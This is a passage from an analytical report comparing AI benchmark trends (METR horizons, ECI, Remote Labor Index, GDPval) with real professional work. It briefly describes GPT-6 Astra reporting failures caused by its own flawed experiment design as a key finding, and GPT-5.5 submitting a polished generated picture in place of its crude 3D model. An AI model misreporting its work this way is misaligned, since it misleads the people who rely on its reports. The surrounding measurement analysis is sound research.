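Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's pay had no significant link to whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the time people took on a question predicted whether weaker models failed it, but not whether the strongest did.

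In parts of the monthly close, as with video, longer tasks are probably not much harder for software. Matching 5,000 bank transactions takes a person far longer than matching 50, but it is the same step repeated. Explaining an unexpected fall in profit, by contrast, might take an hour and involve a dozen steps that depend on one another.

### Whether one ability drives all the scores

If many domains improve at a similar pace, one general ability might be responsible. The ECI relies on this assumption, giving each model a single capability number and predicting every benchmark score from it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the assumption is "of course not the case" but adopts it for simplicity.

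A single capability number for each model predicted benchmark scores fairly well. It was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and its predictions had an average $R^2$ of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The same number predicted METR's time horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.85, while the individual benchmarks with enough data to test had a median of 0.62. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon, even though it is a coding benchmark and so a natural guide to software horizons.

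Other researchers have measured the general factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one such sum explained about half the variation in the data behind the ECI. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70% and finds up to three factors distinguishable from chance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest share, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores.

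A good part of this agreement reflects when the models were released. Suppose scores on an accounting test and a coding test each rise 20 points a year, and each model's scores differ from the two trends by about 10 points, independently on the two tests. A model that beats the trend on one test is then no more likely to beat it on the other. Yet across models released over five years, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.89, because old models do badly on both tests and new models do well on both. Among models released within the same six months, the correlation is about 0.08.

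Krakauer tested whether benchmarks correlate only because scores on all of them rise over time. He fitted a straight line over time to each benchmark and correlated the residuals. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. Removing this trend lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77%. The general factor is therefore weaker but still present, and a model that scores above the trend for its release date in mathematics usually does so in coding and science too.

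Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, six points above the trend line. If benchmark scores correlated only because they all rise over time, those six points would give no reason to expect above-trend performance in accounting. Krakauer's result gives some reason, but his five benchmarks all consist of short problems with checkable answers, and the correlation may only reflect large models beating small ones released in the same month at everything. He also found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure rests on four models, and he treats it as only suggestive.

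Even a share of 100% would not show that all kinds of task improve at the same rate, because this kind of analysis usually first rescales every benchmark to the same spread. That hides differences in pace, as rank correlation does. Epoch AI's domain indices cannot show a common rate either, because they are all scaled to the general index. Epoch AI built its cybersecurity index by adding 34 benchmarks to a pool that had almost none on the subject. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 171 on it and 169 on the general index. The two-point difference suggests only that both models are slightly better at cybersecurity than their general scores imply.

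The variation left after removing the general factor gives a hint about where that factor comes from. Epoch AI found a second component in its data, of borderline significance, that separated models relatively good at agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps) from those relatively good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's models were at the agentic end and OpenAI's at the other. Similarly, in the Rosetta Stone data, Claude models beat their predicted scores on coding and fell short on a test that uses images, while Google's models did the reverse.

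Epoch AI counts this as weak evidence for a "contingent" world, in which developers raise abilities separately, over a "deep" world with one underlying ability. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries may be stronger evidence. If there were a single underlying ability, Anthropic's investment in agentic coding should have made its models equally exceptional at mathematics, but it did not. A cleaner test would check whether an unusual skill that no developer had trained for followed the general factor, though outsiders do not know what the training data contained.

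### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Some skills hardly follow the overall ranking at all. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks models factual questions from fields such as business, law and health, and lets them decline to answer. Its hallucination rate counts how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

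Claude Fable 5.2, which holds the ECI record, also has the highest accuracy on this test, at 79%. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. The next lowest, 8%, is from LFM3-1.7B, a small model far below the frontier in general ability. A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer when it doesn't know.

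The hallucination rate also changes separately from general ability over time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose only modestly. The two models performed about the same on the firm's overall Intelligence Index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, so someone following only the index would have missed one of the largest changes between them. That change matters a great deal in accounting, where making up a plausible figure for a missing invoice does more harm than leaving the line open and asking.

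### Chess and the idea of a single difficulty scale

Tamay Besiroglu's chess example shows the risk of choosing domains for convenience. The conversion that gave programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days gives modern engines decade-long horizons. According to METR's study, computers passed the best humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. A forecaster who used chess to predict Go, another board game with perfect information and a clear winner, would have been nearly 20 years too early.

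A chess engine could only play chess, whereas a single language model can now work on mathematics, coding and office software. This difference is why a general trend deserves more trust today than it would have in 1997. But breadth alone does not show whether different skills improve at the same rate, because a model that learned its skills one at a time, through separate training, would look just as broad.

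*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay posted in 2025, questions whether hours can measure difficulty across different kinds of task. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. A task can be hard because it involves heavy computation, developing new scientific ideas or persuading a stubborn person. The essay also argues that tasks with precise instructions and automatic scoring are the easiest to train on, so scores on benchmarks made up of such tasks may overstate ability on other tasks.

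Switching to an index does not solve the problem of comparing rates. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions determine the size of an ECI point, much as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. An hour of human work at least has a meaning independent of the statistical model used to produce the estimate.

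One reader of the 2025 essay objected to judging the measure by whether it describes differences between people, since AI systems may have quite different bottlenecks. Another compared the horizon trend to scaling laws, which people use to predict how a model's training error falls as the model grows, without a theory of why the laws hold. Commenters also pointed to METR's earlier finding on messy tasks and to the exponential growth it had since measured in other domains. A defender of the essay accepted the results from other domains as evidence against it, "but only a little".

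A common rate of improvement seems about right for the monthly close. The study's doubling times agree, but almost entirely on tasks with a known answer, such as bank reconciliation. Estimating how much overdue debt customers will pay has no known answer to check against, and none of the nine benchmarks gives a rate for it.

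## Test results compared with real work in software and AI research

Software engineering and AI research should be the easiest occupations to forecast from a general trend, because METR's tasks come from the same field as the work. If a time horizon measured on programming tests doesn't carry over to programming inside a company, a forecaster has little reason to expect it to carry over to an accountant's monthly close. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents finish the jobs their own staff give them, which allows a direct comparison between test results and real work.

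### How often agents finish delegated work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers tasks that people in its research organisation gave to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

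Success rates also vary widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. On METR's success curve, with a typical slope of 0.6, making a task 16 times longer would produce the same drop. Task length may explain some of the gap, if the coding tasks also take people longer.

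OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, describes how the company counted successes at that stage. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI used the estimated time a human would take as a proxy for difficulty. It kept only the tasks whose outcomes it could determine, which probably makes the agents look more successful than they were. When an agent is asked to fix a crashed job, there is a clear record of whether the job ran afterwards, but there may be nothing to check when it is asked to work out why an experiment gave disappointing results.

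The November figures count only unassisted successes, a stricter standard than people usually apply when they work with agents. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents and researchers together finished at least 70% of those tasks. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That description implies that a person directs the work, so it doesn't contradict a 35% unassisted success rate on much shorter tasks.

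Researchers changed what they delegated between March and October, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to hand over could explain part of the improvement. Success rates differ enough between kinds of task for this effect to be large. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code tasks throughout, and researchers at first delegate only inference code. If they then switch 39% of their requests to monitoring, overall success rises from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

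People who trust agents more give them harder work, which can also hide progress. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length corrects for some of this, but a two-hour request in October may be vaguer than a two-hour request in March. Running March's requests again with October's agents would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the requests.

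Researchers also seldom delegate decisions. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output through August. The success rates therefore apply to the parts of research that people already thought worth delegating.

Internal figures that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model imply that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company also said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

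### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal figures with the horizons that benchmarks imply. He converted a model's ECI score into the METR horizon expected from that score, then divided the result by the horizon inside each company. All horizons are for 80% success.

| Source of the predicted horizon | Times longer than OpenAI's | Times longer than Google's |
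|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI score of the best models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row starts from a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The top row then corresponds to a predicted horizon of a little over six hours. An agent predicted to succeed four times out of five on a six-hour task therefore does so at work only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes.

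OpenAI's published rates give a similar answer. METR's success curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, so two success rates are enough to find both. If the tasks in October's two bands are taken to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints), the slope is 0.46, the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. The 50% horizon is close to the measured task lengths, but the 80% horizon is an extrapolation to tasks about a seventh as long as the shortest in either band, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

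Naam answers three objections from critics in an addendum. One is that the ECI may not be the right measure to convert from. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra can be used to check the conversion. METR found a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and 80% horizons have usually been a sixth to a quarter as long, so Astra's would be seven to ten hours. That is close to the prediction behind the ratio of 33. The ratio of 133 relies on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, well over twice what METR found for Astra. The larger ratios also compare one company's agents with the best models available anywhere, which mixes the gap between tests and work with the gap between companies. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore more credible.

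Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Anthropic has published less detail, so the evidence is indirect. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

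Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's result as a sign that AI systems may be less than a year from fully automating their own improvement. But Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's data should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a similar speed-up should appear at OpenAI too. OpenAI's researchers used far more agent time, but the number of experiments each of them ran nearly levelled off.

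On either reading, a lead could explain only a small part of Naam's ratio. A factor of 33 is about five doublings of the time horizon, and each doubling corresponds to roughly five ECI points, so Anthropic would need a lead of about 25 points to explain all of it. Claude Fable 5.2's record was five points above GPT-6 Astra's score. Grendel1209 grants that Anthropic's models could still be more useful at work than their scores imply, but that would be a different way in which the benchmark fails to predict real work.

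The last objection is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. METR checks its tasks and removes faulty ones, but a researcher may ask for a fix to a bug in somebody else's system, or for an improvement that no method can deliver. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach an 80% success rate. If 15% were (an illustrative figure), October's success rates on the possible tasks would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes instead of 16. Excluding impossible tasks could therefore halve the gap, but it would still be more than tenfold.

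The 33-fold ratio also exaggerates the difference in difficulty between the two horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. If the same is true of delegated work, going from 12 minutes to 30 takes very little extra ability, even though it accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the ratio.

### Why the work is harder than the tests

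Part of the gap probably comes from how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR uses the time a capable newcomer would need, and in the test by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI's September report describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take. If that human is a researcher who already knows the code, one of OpenAI's hours would equal five to 18 of METR's. The 2.2-hour horizon at 50% success would then be 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, where GPT-6 Astra's measured horizon is about 40 hours.

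This would make Naam's ratio less surprising, but it would matter just as much to an employer, because the agent starts each task with about as much context as a stranger and takes the place of someone who knows the code. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025), the source of the chess and email examples, adds that supplying the missing context might mean recording people's conversations all day. That raises privacy and security problems that a better model doesn't solve.

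Splitting a job into smaller pieces doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose the pieces, pass along the information each one requires, and work out which piece caused a failure. Otherwise, as the Epoch AI essay points out, an AI system that could do every one-second task could in principle do the whole economy's work one second at a time, which is absurd. Anyone who split the monthly close into 500 small checks would have to do the same coordination.

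Real requests also have less definite goals than test tasks, and the result often has to meet standards that nobody wrote down. METR found in a follow-up to its time-horizon study that agents perform substantially worse when people score the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. A program's maintainers may reject a change that passes every test, perhaps because it is hard to read or duplicates existing code. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment.

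Training tends to widen this difference. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best on tasks whose results can be checked. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning is much harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

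Agents can still be very useful when they fail more than half the time. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and in a survey of 101 people the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A failed attempt at a bug fix does little harm if the researcher can see that it failed. An accountant who gets a wrong balance may not find out until an audit, so the same success rate would be less useful to her.

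### Tests of judgment

METR's November update includes tasks where no program can score the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The evaluation designs have improved somewhat, as METR rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. But this kind of rating scale has no natural unit, so it can't provide a doubling time to compare with the one for software. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

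*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. In November, Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found two newer models near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra below it. The sample is too small to show that models got worse, but the results show no sign of the steady gains that the same models made on the general index.

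*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, points the other way. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming so that the model's coding skill would not affect the result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which is at least as fast as the software horizon. If the trend was smooth, models matched the best human attempts about four months before reaching 2.3 times their efficiency.

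Despite their similar names, *TasteVal* and *TASTE* measure different things. In *TasteVal*, the model sees the outcome of each experiment and can change course, and its final score depends on how much computing power it needed. In *TASTE*, the model must predict an expert's opinion of a proposal that nobody has carried out, and the experts don't always agree. A developer could train a model on the first kind of problem by rewarding it for reaching a right answer using less computing power. It is much less obvious what to reward for the second, apart from matching the experts' opinions. This suggests that a skill requiring a lot of judgment can still improve quickly if results come back soon enough to learn from, but eight tasks and 92 pairs are too few to be sure.

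The distinction matters for accounting, where some judgments are easier to verify than they look. A company estimating how much overdue debt its customers will pay has years of old debts with known outcomes, and a developer could train and test a model on those. There is no such record for judging whether a colleague's explanation for an odd balance is believable.

### A fixed gap or a slower rate

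As with domains that lag software, the aggregate trend forecasts well only if the gap between tests and work stays the same size. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fixed factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months, which a forecaster can add to the forecast. The Epoch AI essay put more weight on METR's doubling time than on its estimate of the current horizon, in effect assuming a fixed gap.

Naam believes the gap is growing. By his estimate, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's published rates for March and October allow a rough check, using the same calculation as before. The answer depends on the success rate one cares about, and also on how many of the tasks were impossible:

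| Assumption | Success rate | March horizon | October horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task was possible | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Every task was possible | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% were impossible (illustrative) | 50% | 65 minutes | 3.5 hours | 4 months |
| 15% were impossible (illustrative) | 80% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |

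At 50% success, the horizon at work doubled every four or five months, a little more slowly than METR's, which doubled every 3.6 months. In March, the longest horizon METR had measured, about 12 hours for an Anthropic model, was about 14 times the horizon at work. In the autumn the ratio was about 18, if GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is the right comparison. Each of these numbers is uncertain enough that a constant ratio fits about as well as a slowly growing one.

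At 80% success, Naam's claim that the gap is widening holds up much better, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how many tasks were impossible. If every task was possible, the agents barely became more reliable on short work in seven months. If 15% were impossible, a good part of the apparent stagnation comes from the limit those tasks put on the success rate. Starting from October, the 80% horizon would reach a full working day in seven and a half years if every task was possible, and in a little over two years if 15% were impossible.

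A forecaster could narrow that range by sampling the failures and having a skilled person attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, since people fail too. When METR timed people on one-hour tasks, only about half of the attempts succeeded, although the Epoch AI essay attributes many of the failures to missing expertise and a pay scheme that encouraged people to give up early.

The evidence from other tests is mixed. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks. This supports a fixed gap, as does the three-month doubling in *TasteVal*, but *TASTE* shows no clear improvement. Adding a delay to the software trend looks like a reasonable forecast for work where success soon becomes visible, at least for 50% success. There is not yet a measured rate to extrapolate for work where success takes longer to become visible.

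## What tests built from professional work show

The success rates from OpenAI and Google cover the work of people who mostly write code. For other occupations, the nearest equivalent is a test made from the work itself, in which people decide whether the AI's version is good enough to use. Four such tests cover a wide range of professional work, and their results differ greatly. The best models of 2025 succeeded about 70% of the time on one test, while the best agent of autumn 2025 succeeded 2.5% of the time on another.

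### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 whole projects that professionals had already completed. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project came with the brief, the input files, the finished product, and the hours and price. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few ran past 100 hours, so the averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633.

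An agent receives the brief and the files and must return a finished product. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's output is at least as good as the paid professional's.

In October 2025, an agent called Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%, or six projects. The six were mostly small jobs, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. Evaluators found 46% of all AI output to be of poor quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. The agents did best on sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

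The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers rechecked every output that had passed, which is a better safeguard than the agreement rate.

By mid-2026, the automation rate had begun to rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest rate measured up to then. The announcement rounds some figures inconsistently, but the rates correspond to 15, 20 and 38 of 240 projects. With a sample of this size, Fable 5's true rate could be from about 12% to 21%.

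Part of the rise comes from a better set-up. In the new runs, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor where needed, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Some projects hit the limit, so the rates may be slightly too low. The earlier results came from weaker set-ups, so nobody can tell how much of the sixfold rise since October 2025 is due to the models.

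The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on four earlier agents until its average matched the human one, about 3%, and then ran it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but overrated the newer ones by a factor of two to three. It scored Opus 4.8 above the 15.8% that human evaluators later gave Fable 5. The judge probably makes these errors because it has the same weaknesses as the agents. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

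The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which rules out much of a monthly close. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear.

### Written answers to workplace tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) tested a broader range of tasks in less depth. They started from the task descriptions in O\*NET and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For each task they collected one or two concrete examples whose prompts contained all the necessary information, and five models from a pool of 41 answered each example in no more than 700 words. People with experience of the job then rated every answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would see it. A score of 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, 8 that it matches an average worker's,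 and 9 that it is better. The study has more than 60,000 ratings, on 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate (a score of at least 7) rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, leading models would succeed on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The researchers treat this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

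The title describes two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates improve gradually on tasks of all lengths at once. The MIT data fit a rising tide. Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, but newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at all lengths.

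The design probably overstates the models' ability. The screening removed tasks that GPT-4 rated a poor fit for a language model, and no model had to open a file, find a missing document or ask anyone a question. The researchers could also check the work history of only some raters, in some occupations, though those raters gave scores similar to the others'.

### Blind comparison with experts

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, including accountants and auditors. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work, each with a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which. In the first results, published in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks.

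According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. The essay notes that AI's effect on the economy nevertheless stayed muted. It attributes this to benchmarks needing tasks that are clean and self-contained enough to run quickly and often, unlike most office work. Mazeika and colleagues raise a related objection, that GDPval tests kinds of work many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. A model can be good at those and still fail to finish a project.

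A forecaster can also learn little about any one occupation from an average over 44 of them. A model could score 50% overall by matching the experts half the time in every occupation, or by matching them 90% of the time in half the occupations and 10% of the time in the rest.

The three tests ran on models of roughly the same generation, so their designs probably account for most of the difference in scores:

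| Test | What the model receives | What it must return | Best result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | A prompt with all the information | Up to 700 words that a manager could use unedited | Over 70% (90-minute tasks) |
| GDPval | A task, with reference files | A product that an expert rates as good as another expert's | Just under 50% |
| Remote Labor Index | A brief and files for a whole project | A finished product that a client would accept | 2.5% |

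Models score lower on tests that leave more of the job to them. Suppose three tests covered the monthly close in accounting. The first might supply the facts and require a note explaining why an expense belongs in March. The second might supply a ledger and bank statement and require a reconciliation, and the third might require the full set of accounts. The same model could do well on the first and fail the third almost every time, so a forecaster would have to decide which test counts as "doing accounting."

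### One employer's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, judging the output by what it would accept from an employee. The tasks included short research reports and interactive data tools, and each model had its own workspace and Google account. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, each meeting an average of 65% of the scoring criteria. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

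An employee who submitted any of these outputs would have been asked to revise it. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria. In a pilot experiment it designed, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models under test too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. An employee who did that would have misled colleagues, even if the rest of the report was tidy.

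A simple calculation shows how a model can meet 65% of the criteria and still complete almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has ten criteria, that a client accepts the work only if it meets all ten, and that the model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
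| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 65% to 80% on each criterion raises the acceptance rate from 1% to 11%, and going to 95% raises it to 60%. Real criteria aren't independent, but this pattern may explain part of why the Remote Labor Index stayed near zero for so long and then rose quickly. It also suggests that an acceptance rate near zero is weak evidence that a skill is far off. In October 2025, when evaluators compared agents' outputs with one another instead of with the professional's, newer models generally ranked above older ones, an improvement that the automation rate didn't yet reflect.

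Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. This is sensible for an employer, but it makes the average harder to use as a trend. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work. Hong's November round on newer models, in which none met the employee standard, has the same limitation.

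### Why a flat slope gives a misleading doubling time

Forecasters want to convert results like these into time horizons, so that a 40-hour close can be plotted on the same chart as software tasks. As with video questions, the conversion fails if longer tasks are barely harder for AI, and Mertens and colleagues found that length made little difference to success. They estimated a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in human time, or about 0.08 per doubling. That is far below the minimum of 0.25 that METR required for its comparison of domains, and a typical model on METR's own tasks has a slope of 0.6.

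If a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, a slope of 0.6 implies that it succeeds on 17% of ten-hour tasks, while a slope of 0.08 implies 53%.

To see what this does to the doubling time, add steady progress to METR's success curve:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a + \delta m - \beta \log_2 t$$

As before, $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ the human time. The new terms are $m$, the number of months that have passed, $a$, a constant, and $\delta$, how much the log-odds of success rise each month. For the horizon at some fixed success rate, the left side stays constant, so $\beta \log_2 t$ has to rise by $\delta$ every month. The horizon therefore goes through $\delta/\beta$ doublings a month:

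$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\beta}{\delta}$$

A short doubling time can come from fast progress (a large $\delta$) or a flat curve (a small $\beta$), and you can't tell which from the doubling time alone. Mertens and colleagues found a doubling time of 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.08, $\delta$ is about 0.03 a month, which raises success by eight or nine percentage points a year for tasks near the middle of the range. The next table keeps that rate of progress and changes only the slope.

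| Difficulty slope β | Success on a task ten times as long, starting from 60% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (typical model on METR's suite) | 17% | 20 months |
| 0.33 (METR's data, all models together) | 34% | 11 months |
| 0.08 (MIT study) | 53% | 2.7 months |
| 0.01 (illustrative) | 59% | 10 days |

The MIT researchers give the same warning. In the extreme case, an almost flat curve that shifts up very slightly has a very short doubling time, even though AI can do barely more work than before.

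Models improved far more slowly on the MIT workplace tasks than on software tasks, even though the doubling time was shorter for the workplace tasks (2.7 months, against 3.6 months for software in METR's latest results). At METR's pace, with a slope of 0.6, the odds of success on a fixed software task rise about sevenfold in a year, compared with a factor of about 1.4 on the MIT tasks.

On the MIT curve, a large increase in time horizon can correspond to a small increase in success rate. The curve puts the leading models of late 2025 at 70% success on tasks of an hour and a half. If that 70% horizon doubled every 2.7 months, it would reach 40 hours in about 13 months, a 27-fold increase. By the same curve, success on 40-hour tasks would rise only from 61% to 70% over that period.

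The MIT slope also makes the horizon implausibly sensitive to the chosen success rate. On METR's suite, the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon. With the MIT slope, it would be more than 100,000 times as long. A model with an 80% horizon of five minutes, roughly the longest the study found, would have a 50% horizon of more than four working years. That does not mean the model has an even chance of finishing a four-year project.

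For these reasons, Mertens and colleagues prefer to report how success rates change at a given task length. For the accountant, that measure implies much slower progress. If the log-odds of success keep rising at the same pace, going from 70% to 80% success would take about a year and a half, and going from 70% to the 98% that some work requires would take more than eight years.

### Whether the slope is really flat

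The MIT study has an obvious weakness on this point because its models never did 40 hours of work. A person might spend most of a long task collecting information that the prompt gave the model, and the model's answer had to fit in 700 words however long the task would take a person. If that explains the flat slope, a test on real projects should find a steeper one.

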